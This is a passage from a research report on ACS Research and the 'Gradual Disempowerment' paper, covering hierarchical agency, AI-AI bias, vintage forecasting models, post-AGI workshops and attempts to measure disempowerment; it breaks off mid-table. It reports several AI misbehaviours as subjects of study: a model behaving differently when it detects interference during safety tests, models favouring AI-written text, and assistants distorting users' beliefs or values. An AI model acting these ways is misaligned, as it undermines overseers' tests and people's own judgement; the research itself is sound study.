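Another project concerned conflict inside a single person. In the group's toy model, a person *H* consists of parts *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, which want different things, and a mechanism, such as a vote, that combines their wishes. Researchers hope to find a function *f* that turns *H* into an aligned AI, *A* = *f*(*H*). But if a smoker wants both to have a cigarette and to quit, several different AIs could count as aligned. Serving the smoker would also be easier if those wishes no longer conflicted, which gives an AI a reason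 to change the person it is supposed to serve.

### Agents made of agents

The third project, hierarchical agency, leads most directly to the 2025 paper. Kulveit explained it in a May 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He used a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system is an agent if it can be described briefly and efficiently in terms of its goals. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than an account of the cat's muscles and nerves. By this test, many agents consist of other agents. A firm consists of departments, which consist of people, and a person may have parts with competing desires.

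Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as competing firms or states that threaten each other. Kulveit wants comparable mathematics for the vertical relation between a whole and its parts. Social choice theory covers the upward direction, such as how votes combine into a result, but it is hard to use for describing downward influence, such as a corporation wanting its employees to be more loyal. Models of markets and traders include influence in both directions, but traders in them can only buy and sell, whereas people in a firm also talk, advise and make side deals.

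His main example of a vertical relation gone wrong is a cult, which gains agency at the expense of its members. The problem is hard to state formally because the members approve of what they are doing, and their preferences match the cult's nearly perfectly. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, membership makes both the individuals and the group more capable.

The cult example also poses a problem for the 2025 paper's definition of alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. If AI-driven culture changed what people want, a society could count as well aligned under that definition even if its members had lost most of their agency. A theory of hierarchical agency might provide a better measure, and Kulveit described the search for such a theory as "a bit of a moonshot".

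### Active inference

The group took much of its mathematical inspiration from active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. It starts from the claim that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on mainly the errors in its predictions. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea, and isn't, can reduce the error by dropping the expectation or by picking up the cup. Active inference treats perception and action as the same process of reducing error, and describes both with the same equations.

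This leaves the question of where goals come from, since a system whose only goal was accurate prediction could sit in a dark room. The theory's answer is "fixed priors", expectations that evolution has set and experience cannot revise. A person who gets cold puts on a jumper rather than coming to expect a lower body temperature. Filan was not convinced that the unification works, because beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, whereas desires lead people to change it. For example, looking at a photograph of a cup should not satisfy someone who wants tea. Kulveit replied that the brain can infer the most likely muscle positions given a future in which the hand holds the cup, much as it infers what the eyes will see next. He also admitted that the theory is unfinished, like quantum physics in the 1920s, and suspected that its most ambitious versions overreach.

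Active inference appeals to ACS because it already allows for several competing models inside one mind, which makes it a promising starting point for a theory of agents with parts. Kulveit did not claim to have that theory, but he expected a paper soon on how agents with limited reasoning ability interact. Gavenčiak worked with David Hyland and others on *Free-Energy Equilibria*, a step towards a theory of such interactions. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024) cites that work.

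ACS also ran experiments in which language models negotiated with one another, in one case over a car. A model trained to be helpful may make a poor buyer's agent, because the seller's model can tell it that the deal is too good to miss. Such experiments need only ordinary paid access to commercial models, so a small university group can run them.

### From hierarchical agency to the 2025 paper

Kulveit had already made much of the paper's central argument in the May 2024 interview. He pointed out that corporations run on a mixture of human thinking, spreadsheets and other software. He saw no reason why a corporation or a state could not gradually move more of its thinking to AI and carry on as an agent, while the individual people in it became less and less powerful. He argued that institutions are currently nice to people largely because they run on human brains, which gives people bargaining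 power. "If our brains become less useful, we will lose this niceness by default," he said. He cited oil-rich states as evidence, as the paper later did.

Eight months later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, called this mechanism implicit alignment and based their second and third claims on it. They also gave rough figures for how much the US economy depends on people. About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. In the language of hierarchical agency, the US economy is a composite agent that still runs mostly on human labour and mostly to meet human demand.

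The paper's fifth claim, that a loss of influence in one societal system makes losses in others more likely, applies the idea of coupled interfaces to the economy, the state and culture. The project on ecosystems had already dropped the assumption of a single dominant AI, and the paper's argument likewise does not require an AI that seeks power. These parallels are an interpretation, but the shared authorship and the interview make it very likely that the paper developed directly from the earlier work.

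"Gradual Disempowerment" argues from economics, history and political science rather than the group's earlier mathematics, and has no formal theory of when a composite agent stops serving its parts. Fabien Roger has objected that shareholders would keep control of automated companies. In ACS's terms, his objection concerns the vertical relation between a firm and its owners. A working theory might show when owners would lose control, but without one both sides have to rely on examples and judgement.

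### Who wrote the paper

The six authors gave these affiliations in January 2025:

| Author | Institution |
|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | ACS, Charles University |
| Raymond Douglas | Telic Research |
| Nora Ammann | Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder; ACS |
| Deger Turan | AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit; Metaculus, a forecasting platform |
| David Krueger | Mila, an AI research institute, and the University of Montreal |
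| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto |

Kulveit and Douglas contributed equally to the paper, and the correspondence address is Kulveit's at ACS. The Czech state's research register also lists the conference version, *Position*, as a Charles University research output. ACS can fairly be said to have led the work, but four of the six authors, including one of the two lead authors, listed no connection to the group.

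Some of the links predated the paper. Ammann had been a half-time researcher and research manager at ACS while also building PIBBSS, a fellowship programme she co-founded for research on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. The 2022 announcement had listed Critch and Krueger's research programme, about many people interacting with many AI systems, among those closest to the group's approach.

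Douglas later became a senior researcher at ACS, according to another MATS profile, *Raymond Douglas*. Both lead authors therefore worked there by 2026. On a personal forum profile, Douglas describes the work as understanding agency, especially "how society is going to work once the ais are everywhere".

### Size and output

ACS has probably had about ten members or fewer at any one time. In the 2024 interview, Kulveit named Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Ammann as collaborators. The CTS research page at Charles University, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, adds Marek Hudík, and a 2026 paper adds Douglas, Theia Pearson-Vogel and Martin Vanek. That makes nine people including Kulveit, some of whom have main jobs elsewhere.

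In October 2025, ACS Research advertised three kinds of post in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, on contracts of one to two years at $80,000 to $300,000. A gradual disempowerment fellow would have wide freedom to pursue economic modelling, historical analysis or theory. The other two kinds were in what the group calls LLM psychology, which includes how large language models understand themselves and how ideologies spread between them. The spread of ideologies overlaps with the paper's argument about culture. The group expected the psychology researchers to work closely together, with looser ties to the work on gradual disempowerment, and warned applicants that some of its topics "don't have great feedback loops".

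One line of its research gives the paper's economic argument some experimental support. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues, three of whom were at ACS, asked language models to choose between two items that were the same product, one described by a human and the other by an LLM. When GPT-4 had written the LLM description, GPT-4 chose that item 88% of the time, while research assistants, who did not know who had written what, chose it 28% of the time. If AI agents make more purchasing and hiring decisions, this kind of bias could disadvantage people who write their own text, without anyone intending it.

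The result was weaker for scientific papers. GPT-4 preferred papers with GPT-4's abstracts 77% of the time, but the human assistants also did so 60% of the time, so the abstracts may have been better. The human sample was small, and the models are now several generations old. The first version of the study was subtitled "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found no detectable tendency for models to prefer their own text to other models' text. A preference that all models share is harder for human sellers to escape by dealing with a different model.

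Other work by the group has little to do with gradual disempowerment. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can detect interference with its own internal states. They altered the model's stored representation of the first part of a conversation to shift it towards a concept such as death or truth. They then stopped interfering and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When they asked only the question, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they first gave the model a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, the figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The effect varies between models, and in a larger model from another company the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. The study matters for safety tests that alter a model's internal states,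 because a model that notices the alteration may behave differently.

Judging from these examples, roughly 40% of ACS's work seems to concern gradual disempowerment, and the rest mainly LLM psychology and the theory of agents. One of the three advertised posts was for gradual disempowerment. Of four lines of published work in 2025 and 2026, two address it directly: the paper with its conference version, and a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that Douglas co-wrote. The work on AI-AI bias is relevant but began earlier as a separate project, and the introspection research is on a different subject. The true share could easily be a quarter or a half, since the projects differ in size, outside collaborators did part of the work, and years of work on an unfinished theory of hierarchical agency have produced few publications.

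## Turning the argument into research questions

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggested four groups of remedies: measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and aligning whole societal systems. Researchers could turn only some of these into studies.

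### The four groups of remedies

Measurement needs the least work to become a research project. Researchers would choose a quantity, such as the share of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, and track it over time. Several groups have since tried to build such measures.

The limits on AI include rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue. Researchers could test some of these policies on a small scale. In the hypothetical housing office, the council could ask half of its officers to decide every tenth case without seeing the agent's draft. After two years, researchers could plant errors in the drafts and compare how many each half catches. This would show whether the rule preserves skill, but not whether a council or a company could keep paying for it while its rivals did without, which is the harder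 problem for any limit on AI.

The paper suggests strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. In a trial of delegates, people could let an AI negotiate a contract for them and later judge whether they would have agreed to the terms. Greenblatt's reply to the paper relies on such delegates, so these trials would provide evidence on that dispute.

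The last group, aligning whole systems, does not yet include a specific study because nobody has precisely described what success would be. The theory of hierarchical agency that ACS has been looking for might provide that description. Douglas has described the goal as a "friendly Leviathan", a state or civilisation that is neither too strong nor absent. Douglas's best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned AI systems to work out the theory.

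### Douglas's list of projects

In May 2025 Douglas published a list of research projects for others to take up, including historical case studies, formal models, simulations, benchmarks and replies to critics. Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans submitted. Seven had arrived by the time of a later update.

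One question, still open in late 2026, is whether property rights would protect people who own things but no longer do useful work. Douglas expects that they would not by default, and complains that many existing models are built on the assumption that they will hold. A historian could list groups that kept legal title to their wealth after other people had taken over production, and record what share of total wealth each group still held fifty years later. Duvenaud's example, in Wiblin's summary of their interview, is the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud knows, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. A fair list would also include pensioners, whom states keep paying though they produce little. But pensioners vote and have working children,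 so the historian would have to separate the protection that comes from law from that which comes from being useful to someone.

Another project is to simulate societies of AI agents. Douglas wants to know which ideas spread among AI systems, what makes them spread, and whether a group of AIs can escape an arrangement that is bad for all its members. Researchers could give several hundred agents jobs and contacts, teach a few of them a catchy but wasteful habit, and count how many have it after each round. If the habit spread while the agents' work got worse, that would support the paper's claim that culture can drift once human minds no longer carry it. Others have done parts of this. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that simulated villages and small economies were becoming a new field, though the models were still "very ridiculously oversimplified". The simulated agents also learned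 language from human writing and have picked up human habits, so a simulation may understate how strange a machine culture could become.

A third idea is to change what developers compete on. Most benchmarks score an AI working alone. Douglas proposes scoring a person and an AI together, which is more expensive because it requires human volunteers. Suppose model A scores 80 alone and 78 with a person, while model B, which asks more questions, scores 75 alone and 88 with a person. Model B would rank second on an ordinary benchmark but first on a team benchmark. If developers trained for team benchmarks, people might stay useful for longer. Researchers have run many experiments on human-AI teams, but developers still mainly advertise what their models can do alone. The benefit may not last. In chess, for some years after computers overtook the best players, a person with a computer could beat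 a computer alone, but the programs improved until the person had little to add.

The fourth project is to work out how gradual disempowerment would interact with other dangers. The 2025 paper mostly holds those dangers fixed, which makes the argument easier to follow but less realistic. A team could run scenario exercises that vary the speed of job losses, the reliability of AI and the strength of governments, and see which policies help in most of them. Douglas guesses that putting all advanced AI development into one national laboratory would reduce racing and therefore misalignment, but could make a coup more likely and weaken citizens against the state. Nobody has yet published a full exercise of this kind that settles the matter, and Hadshar's 2025 profile listed the relative importance of the routes as an open question.

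Douglas also noticed that some readers thought the paper was mainly about competition. But people can become self-destructive without any rival benefiting, for example through an addictive drug. One exercise Douglas suggests is to imagine a world government strong enough to regulate all competition and ask which parts of the problem would remain. Officials inside that government would still compete for promotion and flatter their superiors. The exercise matters because much of the debate with Greenblatt and Krueger concerned competition, and a treaty that solved competition might not solve the whole problem.

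### Forecasting with models of the past

Answers to questions about society decades from now can't be checked yet, so Duvenaud proposes training a language model only on text written before some past date and testing how well it predicts what came next. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, calls these "vintage" models and explains the idea in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*.

In this method, researchers train a model on text up to 1930 and measure the probability it assigns to real newspaper headlines from 1940. They adjust the "scaffolding", meaning the prompts and tools around the model, until its forecasts improve. They then put the same scaffolding around a model trained on text up to 2025 and use it to forecast 2035. If the scaffolding worked on the past, that gives some reason to trust it about the future, and the results show which kinds of forecast deserve more confidence.

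Researchers can score a forecast by calculating the surprise of the real text, with lower scores being better. If the model gave a headline the probability *p*, the headline's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1 in 64 gives a surprise of 6 bits, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits.

Yes-or-no questions give away part of the answer, because someone writing them about the 1930s will mostly ask about things that happened or nearly happened. Duvenaud said that if a visitor from the future asked whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, he would start to worry. Free text avoids this problem because the model has to spread its probability over every possible headline.

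But the score also depends on style. Suppose model A gives the event in a headline twice the probability that model B does, which puts A ahead by 1 bit. The headline also contains the president's new nickname, and A gives that a probability of 1 in 64 while B gives it 1 in 8, which puts A behind by 3 bits on the nickname. B gets the better score overall, although A predicted the event better.

By April 2026 the project had produced talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training it on text from before 1931. They measured its surprise (how improbable the model rated a text) on short descriptions of historical events. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially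 those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect from a model with little information about later decades, but it does not yet show that talkie can forecast well.

The main technical difficulty is keeping later knowledge out. Old books carry wrong dates, modern introductions and notes from the people who scanned them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that one model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still writes "Digitized by Google", and that talkie showed knowledge of who was president in 1936 despite its earlier cutoff. Duvenaud's team uses language models to find such errors. For instance, a model can flag a mention of genetic engineering as too modern for a text supposedly from the 1930s.

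It would be much cheaper to take a modern model and tell it to forget everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models and 470 resolved questions from Metaculus, and found that it did not work. If it had, the models would have done equally well on questions resolved before and after their training data ended. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that larger modern models can recall economic outcomes when given only a date, and that such leaks are hard to detect from forecasts. With 150 forecasts over 50 quarters, its main test could reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if it was at least about 9 to 13 percent, which was larger than any advantage it estimated. A back-test can therefore show no sign of a leak because it has too few forecasts.

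Gradual disempowerment makes this worse, because large changes in who holds power are much rarer than quarterly economic figures. Even with perfect data, researchers could test vintage models only on years when economies and armies needed people, and the paper's central claim is about what happens when they don't. A method could predict the 1940s very well and still fail after that change. Duvenaud accepts that the future will be harder to predict than the past.

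He nevertheless hopes that politicians could use such forecasts as a neutral source. A leader who wants rivals to accept an agreement that requires sacrifices could point to a model that everyone already trusts. This would partly answer the objection that good advice doesn't help people who are competing, since a shared forecast might make it easier for them all to stop together. Each would still have a reason to break the agreement later.

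### The workshops

Four of the paper's six authors started a series of workshops on what they call "post-AGI" questions, meaning what happens after AGI exists.

| Date | Place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Vancouver, beside ICML | Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria |
| 3 December 2025 | San Diego, overlapping with NeurIPS | Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance |
| 23 and 24 May 2026 | Berkeley | Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria (third workshop) |

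An equilibrium here is a situation that persists because nobody with the power to change it has a reason to. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised the July workshop (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). All of them except Ammann also helped organise the December one. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes the participants as a "highly curated mix" from universities, industry, government and philanthropy. It lists thirteen talks but gives no attendance figure.

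The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened the July workshop by asking whether good values can compete with "locusts", beings that want only to use all available resources to copy themselves. One hopeful answer, in Schaeffer's notes, is that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for the bad ones and use the resources they gain differently. Greenblatt had made the same argument against Krueger's two-team example. Carlsmith listed this answer as an assumption that could fail for many reasons. Good values can themselves be a disadvantage, for example if they forbid copying a strategy that is effective but cruel. The alternatives are to coordinate or to restrict how agents may compete.

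Richard Ngo expected future beings to differ greatly in intelligence and power, and suggested the parent-child relationship as a model for how they could live together. Fazl Barez asked which AI capabilities help states and which help citizens. Kirthana Singh Khurana compared AI systems with corporations, which lawmakers have long tried to align with the public good. An audience member suggested studying how corporations drift away from their shareholders, which could help settle Roger's disagreement with the paper about how much control shareholders have.

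Tianyi Qiu presented empirical work on feedback between people and language models. A model is trained on what people write, people adjust their writing after reading its output, and the next model is trained on that writing. This loop can fix in place a belief that starts out only slightly more common than others. The talk was one of the few in July with data on a mechanism from the paper's argument about culture.

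Jacob Steinhardt made the most concrete proposal, which was to fill the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems doing useful work and acting on good values. Anyone who trains a model on internet text would then get a better-behaved model by default. Duvenaud compared these examples to moral fables for AIs, though he doesn't think the idea fully solves any problem. He told 80,000 Hours that Steinhardt came up with it only because he was invited to speak. The proposal mainly addresses AI systems with bad values, but the 2025 paper's argument would still apply to well-behaved systems that companies use to replace their staff.

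The December workshop was about what should happen next, assuming that AI would be transformative and that people could control or align it. Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues announced it in late October in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025). The draft programme listed talks by the economist Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI, Alex Tamkin on automation and augmentation, Anders Sandberg on "cyborg Leviathans", and Beren Millidge on when competition leads to values that people would recognise as their own.

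One of the organisers later reported Anna Yelizarova's point that a global basic income would be enormously expensive. Ten dollars a day for eight billion people comes to about $29 trillion a year, around a quarter of today's world economy. A commenter objected that AI would create so much wealth that a small share of it would be enough. If the economy grew tenfold and ten dollars still bought the same things, the payment would fall to about 2.5% of output, so Yelizarova may be right about the near term and the commenter about later. The years in between are the dangerous ones, because people might lose their wages before the economy had grown enough to fund the payment, and by the time it had, they might have little leverage to demand it.

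*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) announced the two-day Berkeley meeting on political economy, the roles AI systems might take in society, and cultural and moral change. The announced speakers included Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future", Critch on "Schelling Goodness", Krueger on how a pause in AGI development would work, Michael Muthukrishna on cultural evolution, and Sean Lavelle on AGI and military instability.

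### Does competition between states harm their citizens?

At the July workshop, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technology can lead states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model in which technology does not necessarily have this effect.

According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes's argument starts from two premises. How a society organises its institutions affects both how well its members live and how well it competes with other societies. Institutions that compete badly disappear or give way to ones that compete better. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that spend less on their citizens, those institutions will spread, even if the technology looks harmless and nobody wants people to suffer. Duvenaud summarised the result as an arms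 race that takes money from the poor.

Schaeffer wondered in the notes whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". The premises are modest, but the conclusion also requires strong competition and a technology that makes it advantageous to neglect citizens. Competition has sometimes helped citizens instead. In Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud attributes the rise of democracy to competition, because schooling people and giving them a say in government made a country richer and stronger in war. The two accounts are compatible, because competition favours whatever makes a state strong. It helps citizens while the state needs their skills and may hurt them afterwards. MacInnes's argument therefore offers a mechanism for the paper's third claim, but both rely on the untested premise that AI will make citizens much less useful.

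Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how more successful strategies spread, to argue that when only two states compete, there is a stable equilibrium in which both still spend a lot on their citizens' welfare. The equilibrium is stable in the sense that a state that departs from it does worse.

A simpler model than Patell's shows why the number of states could matter. Suppose each year every state either looks after its citizens or puts everything into competing. While all of them look after their citizens, each gets a payoff of 10 a year. A state that switches to competing alone gains 3 from each rival for one year. The others then switch too, and every state gets 6 a year from then on.

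Let *d* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year, so that *d* = 0.9 means it values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. With *n* states, switching brings 10 + 3(*n* − 1) now and 6 a year later, while staying brings 10 every year. No state gains by switching as long as

*d* ≥ 3(*n* − 1) / (3(*n* − 1) + 4).

Governments can also switch for domestic reasons, such as a coup or a reckless leader. The last column assumes that each state has a 5% chance of this every year, independently of the others.

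| Number of states | Lowest *d* at which none gains by switching | Chance that nobody switches for domestic reasons in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 36% |

Even fairly impatient governments have a reason to keep looking after their citizens when there are only two states. When there are twenty, governments have that reason only if they care almost as much about next year as about this one, and in most years some state breaks the arrangement anyway. Treaties and inspections could help, but there is more to inspect as the number of states grows.

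The result also assumes that the other states notice a switch within a year and can still punish it. If advanced AI gives the first state to switch a permanent lead, its rivals can no longer punish it, and having only two states would not protect anyone. A slower technology, or one whose use is easy to see from outside, would make the hopeful result more likely.

Patell's reply therefore answers the view that competition always erodes welfare well, but it is a weaker answer to MacInnes, who claims only that strong enough competition can erode it. The world has more than two states, although two lead in AI, and companies compete inside each. Even if states pay for welfare in equilibrium, citizens might not keep any say. They could live well at the discretion of a government that no longer needs them, which is relative disempowerment.

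The exchange narrowed the disagreement to questions researchers could investigate, such as how many serious competitors there are, how quickly they notice a change, and how large a lead one year brings. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he was happy to see someone take a position clear enough to rebut. The workshop led to the reply, but this line of research had begun earlier. MacInnes and colleagues published work on the subject in a political science journal in December 2024, a month before the disempowerment paper.

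### A separate workshop at ICLR

P-AGI held a workshop with a similar name, the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, on 26 April 2026 in Rio de Janeiro at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. It was about how researchers can do work that stays relevant once AGI is widely available. It focused mainly on science, including how people can keep up with automated research and what will count as a contribution. Crisostomi, Santilli and colleagues' *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* lists six organisers, none of whom organised the July or December workshops. The two communities overlap a little, since Tamkin and Barez had papers on its programme and also took part in the other series.

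One accepted paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), tries to express gradual disempowerment in equations. Sahoo argues that governments attend to visible crises at the expense of slow dangers, that AI systems will make this worse, and that officials will lose the ability to overrule AI as they get less practice.

The central equation follows *C*, the capacity of people to challenge AI recommendations, from one year to the next:

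*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *α*)

*D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI. *δ* is the yearly loss from delegation, which Sahoo sets at 8%, and *α* is a further 9% loss that applies only when people don't use their capacity. Sahoo reports that capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years with slower losses and 8 to 12 with faster ones. Since the point of no return appears in every case, Sahoo concludes that it does not depend on the particular numbers.

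But the equation guarantees this result. The expression in brackets is never greater than 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. With full delegation and no practice, people keep 83% of their capacity each year and are down to a tenth of the original after about 12 years. Smaller annual losses only delay the fall to a tenth. If training restored 10% of the original capacity each year, capacity would instead settle at 59% of where it began. The equation leaves out the main question, which is whether governments can afford that much training. The equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the most ambitious set of reforms.

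The data have problems too. Sahoo cites experiments in which people lost 10 to 15% of their ability to correct an AI each month and derives a yearly loss of about the same size, but losing 10% a month adds up to about 72% a year. To test the argument, Sahoo uses US federal spending on prevention, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 after inflation. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of the total budget, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so the percentages must be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. No AI system allocated that budget, so the figures could show at most that crises crowd out prevention.

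Sahoo acknowledges that the parameters are uncertain and that one country is not enough. The paper is more useful for its list of things to observe, such as how often officials challenge an AI's recommendation and how long prevention experts stay in their jobs. A council could measure the first of these now. The equations add little to the 2025 paper's verbal argument because they assume the part that critics dispute.

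### Duvenaud's verdict

A month after the July workshop, Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. He wrote that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold", but added that humanity was not obviously doomed.

This is one organiser's judgement, and the workshop was a poor test of it. Most of the recorded talks last less than ten minutes, and nobody had asked the speakers to describe a complete good future. Duvenaud wished he had pressed them for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He also gave no standard for what would count as plausible. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's argument could say that asking AI what to do, through loyal representatives with real bargaining power, is a respectable plan.

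Still, the verdict is consistent with other evidence. The authors had said much the same in January. After the December workshop, one of the organisers wrote that nobody had good answers to how the world could be nice for people, but that participants were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question. An attendee was less positive and recalled fairly little specific discussion of economics or politics after AGI, mostly because it was nobody's job to think about these questions.

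Duvenaud had hoped that the July workshop would make people realise that there was no plan, but worried that it would instead make it look as if "experts are calmly handling the situation". His report on the December workshop gives this worry a little support. He wrote that people seemed to become less pessimistic mainly when they saw others working hard on the problem, and more pessimistic when they thought about it themselves. This is an impression from one meeting, and a commenter who had not attended found it surprising. But if it is right, a growing series of workshops could reassure people without any progress on the problem. Duvenaud saw no easy solution, since he doubted that a conference about the lack of a plan would be productive or attract much attention.

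### From the 2025 programme to the 2026 programme

One way to check for progress is to see whether later workshops took up questions that earlier ones left open. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025) listed five questions for the July workshop, including whether aligning individual AIs with individual people could be enough to solve global coordination problems, whether harsh competition must destroy values that don't help anyone compete, and what evidence could show which trajectory the world is on.

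Of these questions, the one about values has most clearly persisted. Carlsmith asked it in July 2025. Millidge's December talk was narrower, judging by its title, and concerned the conditions under which competition produces recognisable values and is compatible with what people care about. The May 2026 announcement returned to nearly the original question, whether any equilibrium preserves "non-competitive human values", which suggests that the earlier talks had not settled it.

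One question on Douglas's list, from May 2025, was which dangers would remain if AI delegates could bargain for everyone at no cost. Seb Krier seems to have taken up the idea a year later, when he was due to speak in Berkeley on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale". The name refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can reach an efficient outcome by bargaining if bargaining is free and it is clear who owns what. A town could then pay a data centre to be quieter, or the data centre could pay the town to accept the noise. The result doesn't cover people who own too little to offer anything, so even with perfect delegates, people would need some prior guarantee of ownership.

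Christiano's topic, a typical and reasonably good future, was closer to what Duvenaud had found missing than anything on the July programme. Krueger's talk on pausing departed from the earlier workshops in a different way, because they had mostly been about how to live with AGI, and a pause would postpone it.

Other lines of research are harder to trace from July 2025 to May 2026. None of the speakers announced for May had given a talk in July. New people bring new expertise, and Muthukrishna's work on cultural evolution fits one of the paper's main arguments, but a field also needs people who return with an improved model or a reply to their critics. The May announcement listed no further exchange between MacInnes and Patell, and Lavelle's talk on military instability was the closest to their subject. None of the three themes in the announcement directly matched the July question about what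 evidence would show which trajectory the world is on.

More of the cumulative work took place between the workshops. The historical language model was still a plan with a handful of contributors in August 2025, and it was public by April 2026. Duvenaud's later posts include studies of disempowerment in everyday AI use and of how AI systems understand their own identity. The organisers also began to publish recordings and transcripts of the December talks, starting with Korinek's. Researchers who missed the meetings can now respond to specific claims, as Patell did to MacInnes.

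## Attempts to measure disempowerment

The easiest AI figures to collect measure how much people use it, but high use can mean that people have become either weaker or more capable. David Krueger made this criticism of proposed measures in early 2026, in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. His example is a world in which everyone uses AI to write all of their code. Those people are not necessarily disempowered, and many would be glad to have AI do this work. Adoption figures don't distinguish programmers who decide what a program should do and notice when it does something else from those who accept whatever the AI writes and could not tell if it were wrong. The first group may have gained influence through AI, while the second has lost some.

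The criticism applies to *Tracking AI Influence*, a website motivated by concern about gradual disempowerment that gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. Social statistics are also hard to interpret. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he had once suggested tracking the rate of sexually transmitted diseases, since a steep fall could mean that people had become too isolated to meet one another. However, a breakthrough in public health could also cause a steep fall.

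Krueger's own suggestions are mostly to test what people can still do, such as whether they can predict how a system will behave. An artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered in this sense, whereas someone who prompts an image generator mostly picks from what it offers. Researchers could also survey and interview people, although someone who has lost influence without noticing can't report it. A third option is to send human overseers cases that they ought to flag and count how many they let through, to check whether they are rubber-stamping the AI's decisions.

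Mathematical definitions of power, which roughly measure how many outcomes an agent could bring about, might also help. But Krueger points out that a person isn't particularly empowered if an AI hands them a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons.

A commenter on the post liked the idea of testing overseers but expected it to catch mainly the failures that testers think of in advance. Testing individual overseers would also miss cases where one spots an error but does nothing for fear of liability, or reports it to an institution that takes months to respond.

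### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest body of data so far is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and the other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written the 2025 paper. They presented the work at ICML in 2026.

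The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they don't really hold that view, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

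The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about the illness. Whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses that position.

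Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of disempowerment potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely, and looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message. Finally, models summarised and grouped the conversations so that the researchers could study common patterns without reading users' chats.

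Anthropic published approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What "severe" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
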